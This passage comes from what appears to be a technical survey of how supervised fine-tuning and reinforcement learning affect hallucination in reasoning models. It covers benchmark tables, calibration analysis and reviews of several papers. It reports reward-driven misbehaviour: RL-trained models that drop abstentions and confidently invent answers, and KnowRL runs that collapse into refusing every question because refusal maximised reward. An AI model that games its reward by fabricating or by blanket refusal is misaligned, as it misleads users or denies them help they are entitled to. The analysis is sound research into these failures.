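| Qwen3-32B | The same model with reasoning off | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B, a chat model | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Its base model | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| **Reinforcement learning only** | | | |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Its base model | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
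| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| **SFT only** | | | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Its base model | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

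All four models trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning improved on both TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The three trained with reinforcement learning alone lost between 5.6 and 29.9 points on TriviaQA, and two of them also fell on SimpleQA. The five trained with SFT alone lost between 0.4 and 9.6 points on the average of the two tests. Yao and colleagues conclude that SFT followed by reinforcement learning generally reduces hallucination, while either stage alone tends to increase it.

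They then looked for an explanation in the wrong answers of one model of each type. In flaw repetition, a model goes over the same mistaken idea in different words, sometimes until it runs out of space. Asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about fear, DeepMath-Zero repeated an invented line over and over and never gave an answer. In a think-answer mismatch, the final answer contradicts the reasoning. A distilled model settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of the Red Hot Peppers, then answered "Fred Hager". (Yao and colleagues list Keppard as the correct answer, but Jelly Roll Morton founded the band.)

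| Model | Training | Flaw repetition, SimpleQA / TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA / TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT and reinforcement learning | 5.6% / 5.8% | 1.0% / 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 17.8% / 14.7% | 4.6% / 4.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT only | 9.7% / 17.9% | 1.0% / 1.7% |

The percentages are shares of each model's wrong answers, and the two behaviors together account for a minority of them. DeepMath-Zero got 65.6% of TriviaQA questions wrong. If no wrong answer had both behaviors, and every one with either would otherwise have been right, the two behaviors would explain about 12.5 of the 20.1 points it lost. The real share is probably smaller. Model size could also matter, since the model with the fewest such errors has 32 billion parameters and the other two have 7 billion.

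The third finding concerns calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Yao and colleagues asked each question ten times and took the share of runs that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. They grouped answers by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

where $n_m$ of the $n$ answers fall into group $m$, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is their accuracy and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ their average confidence. A model that gives the same answer in nine runs out of ten but is right only half the time has a gap of 0.4.

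The error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 in GLM-4-Z1-32B. It rose from 0.114 to 0.156 in DeepMath-Zero, from 0.110 to 0.183 in Qwen3-14B and from 0.112 to 0.127 in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The directions of these changes support the theory, but the distilled 14B model ended up almost as well calibrated as the GLM model with the supposedly better training. Yao and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether its answer will be right. The probe's results shouldn't count as evidence, because nine of its ten published accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, which looks like a copying error.

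### What the comparison can't separate

No pretrained model in the first table appears with all three kinds of training, so the effect of training type can't be separated from the effects of model family, size and data. Qwen2.5-32B comes closest, with one descendant trained only by reinforcement learning and another only by SFT, but none trained by both. The SFT descendant lost less on both tests.

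The comparison models also differ by type. Nearly all the one-stage models are compared with pretrained models, but only one of the four successes, GLM-4-Z1-32B, is. Two of the other comparison models, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4-9B, had already been through their developers' chat training, which may have lowered their factual accuracy and made them easier to beat. Qwen3-32B was compared with itself with reasoning switched off. The weights were the same in both cases, so the gain shows the benefit of reasoning while answering, not the effect of training order. GLM-4-Z1-32B's gain of 0.6 points on SimpleQA is only about one standard error, though its gain on TriviaQA is well beyond chance.

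Yao and colleagues did not test R1-Zero, the best-known model trained without SFT. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1-Zero did as well on SimpleQA as the finished R1 and about five points better than DeepSeek-V3, which scored 24.9%. That doesn't fit the claim that reinforcement learning without a cold start increases hallucination, at least for a very large model trained on a varied set of problems. The three models that Yao and colleagues tested are much smaller, and their developers mostly aimed at formal reasoning.

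Accuracy is also a poor measure of hallucination because a false answer, an "I don't know" and an endless loop all count as wrong. MiMo's drop from 45.4% to 15.5% could mean that it invented far more facts, or that it often failed to produce a readable answer, which would be a format error. Accuracy can also rise while hallucination gets worse, since a model that guesses more can get more questions right and still state more falsehoods.

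Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they analyzed released models whose training they didn't control, and they call for stricter comparisons. Their results make the missing cold start a plausible cause of the losses, but don't show that adding one would have prevented them.

### More hallucination despite SFT

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared six ordinary chat models with six reasoning models on three hallucination tests and found that the reasoning models hallucinated much more often. One of their pairs was DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which Yao and colleagues had counted as a success.

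The two results could both be true because the benchmarks test different things. TruthfulQA and its Chinese counterpart HalluQA test for misconceptions. In HaluEval, the model judges which of two candidate answers is correct. SimpleQA and TriviaQA mainly test factual recall. Long reasoning could help a model recall facts and still give it more opportunities to reach a popular but false answer.

Four of the six reasoning models were distilled, meaning they learned from R1's output by SFT and had no reinforcement learning of their own. The evidence that reinforcement learning increases hallucination even after SFT therefore comes only from R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Li and Ng also examined 200 HaluEval questions by hand and traced most of R1's mistakes to wrong steps in its reasoning. But they chose questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, so the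 sample can show how R1 fails but not how often it does better than DeepSeek-V3.

They offer a mathematical explanation based on a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$, its training signal is zero most of the time and occasionally large. In their simplified setting,

$$\frac{\text{variance of the training signal}}{(\text{its average})^2}=\frac{1-p}{p}$$

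The ratio is 1 when the model is right half the time and 99 when it is right once in a hundred tries, so learning on hard problems is very noisy. A model must also keep trying varied answers to find a correct one, which raises the chance of false statements. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never receives a reward that could change that answer.

This explains why reinforcement learning might leave errors in place better than it explains why it would create new ones on factual questions outside the training set. Li and Ng's remedy suggests a simpler cause, which is that the reward ignores the reasoning that leads to the answer. They had another model check each sentence of the reasoning against a source text, scoring it 1 if the source supports it, −1 if the source contradicts it and 0 otherwise. They added the average score to the reward and also penalized contradicted sentences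 in otherwise successful answers. This reduced hallucination and improved performance in mathematics for models based on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Two surveys from 2026 treat the dispute as open. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, present both results without choosing between them. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, searched 58 sources for one showing that a single change, with everything else held equal, made a model better at reasoning and less reliable about facts. They found none. They add that this leaves the trade-off unresolved and doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless.

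### Rewards for guessing

There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to abstain. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, built a set of mathematics problems that are unanswerable because information is missing or ambiguous. Standard reinforcement learning could cut models' refusal rate on these problems by more than 80%, and the models confidently gave made-up answers instead. Including 10% unanswerable problems in the training data restored most of the appropriate refusals, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary problems.

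GRPO's formula shows how this can happen. In the earlier example with 4 correct answers out of 16, suppose one of the 12 others had been "I don't know". An ordinary checker gives it no reward, so it has the same advantage of −0.58 as a false answer. Training therefore makes abstaining less likely on questions the model sometimes answers correctly. When all 16 attempts fail, abstaining would be the right response, but the rewards are then equal, so the model doesn't learn to prefer it.

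Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations originate in pretraining. If nothing in the data lets a model tell a true statement from a false one, such as a stranger's real birthday from an invented one, some false statements are statistically unavoidable. They say hallucinations persist after later training because most tests are graded like an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, so a model, like a student, scores best by guessing.

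A little arithmetic makes the incentive clear. Let a correct answer score 1, a wrong one $-c$ and an abstention 0, and let $p$ be the chance that the model's best guess is right. Guessing pays when

$$p-c\,(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty ($c=0$), guessing is worthwhile if the model has any chance of being right, while with $c=3$ it should answer only if that chance is above 75%. The 60% threshold in Kang and colleagues' abstention experiment corresponds to $c=1.5$.

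Most prominent tests have no such penalty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight that mark answers only as right or wrong, including GPQA, MATH and IFEval. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change how the leading benchmarks are scored. They argue that adding hallucination tests would not be enough while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

If they are right, SFT alone can't solve the problem. Supervised examples can teach a model to say "I don't know", as several experiments in the Llama 2 70B section did, but later training that gives no credit for that answer will discourage it. This argument about incentives doesn't predict how quickly a particular model will lose the habit. A model may keep it on factual questions if reinforcement learning covers only mathematics. The results of Shi and colleagues are reason for concern, but both the training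 and the test were in mathematics.

The more direct remedy is to change the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives models partial credit for abstaining. Moderate credit substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Supervised fine-tuning on abstention before reinforcement learning with this reward could also help models recognize more of the questions they should decline, when applied carefully.

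### Experiments that change only the cold start

Several teams have run the same reinforcement learning with and without a cold start, a comparison Yao and colleagues could not make. Most of these experiments measured task performance and stability.

A supervised start has its clearest effect on format. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) trains models to search for information by issuing commands in JSON, a structured text format. Without a cold start (supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning), the model occasionally collapsed partway through training and wrote garbled commands that the program couldn't execute. This never happened with a cold start, but both versions finished with about the same accuracy.

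*InftyThink+* (2026) trains models to reason over several rounds in a fixed structure. It reports that reinforcement learning without a supervised cold start collapsed in the same way in two runs with identical settings. R1-Zero trained successfully without SFT, but it started from a much larger pretrained model and had a simple format to learn.

The effect on accuracy varies. *Think, Look, and Revise*, a 2026 project on models that answer questions about images, tested each combination on a model with 3 billion parameters:

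| Training | CountBench (counting objects) | CVBench (visual questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 71.98 | 75.34 |
| SFT only | 72.41 | 77.89 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 74.92 | 83.83 |

*Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) is a rare case where supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together clearly beat either one alone in the same model. In *MM-ReCoder* (2026), where models write code to reproduce a chart, leaving out the cold start lowered performance by only about one percent. That experiment also showed that the cold-start examples must cover the behavior the developer wants. After a cold start on single replies, reinforcement learning failed to teach the model to correct its own code, because the model was too weak at multi-turn conversations.

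A cold start can also harm a model. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on a finished vision model with the same training after SFT on reasoning examples from a public dataset. The version with SFT scored lower on all three benchmarks (61.7 vs. 66.1, 64.3 vs. 71.2 and 53.5 vs. 56.4). SFT had already damaged the model, and reinforcement learning didn't repair it. The developers attribute this to low-quality examples. Hu and colleagues describe similar findings in text models, where reinforcement learning can partly restore abilities lost in SFT, but not fully once SFT has badly overfitted the model.

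*ASTER* (2026) also varied the content of the cold start. The researchers ran reinforcement learning on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, either directly or after SFT on one of three datasets that show how to use a programming tool. All three supervised starts led to better planning, coding and error handling, as judged by GPT-5, and the researchers' own dataset gave the largest improvement. But the Qwen3 model had already been through its developer's reasoning training, so even the version without a cold start had had some SFT.

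One experiment of this kind does involve factual questions. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) repeated the training of KnowRL, a method that uses GRPO to make reasoning models more truthful. Its correctness reward is 2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for abstaining. If $p$ is the probability of being right, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when $2p-(1-p)>1$, or $p>2/3$.

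With a cold start, the model declined only 0.2% of questions toward the end of training. All the runs without a cold start collapsed into refusals, as did runs at the learning rate in the published code. The reward encourages this collapse in a small model facing hard questions, since a model that always abstains receives a reward of 1 each time. The cold start seems to have kept the model answering even though refusing would have brought a higher reward, much as supervised examples kept the search agent's commands valid.

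Neither outcome is a clear success for truthfulness. A model that refuses everything is useless even though it never hallucinates, and one that almost never refuses must guess when it doesn't know the answer. The released KnowRL model declines most SimpleQA questions. Its score rose from 2.0 to 5.7 in Amatya and colleagues' test, but the metric excludes refusals, so answering fewer questions is enough to raise the score.
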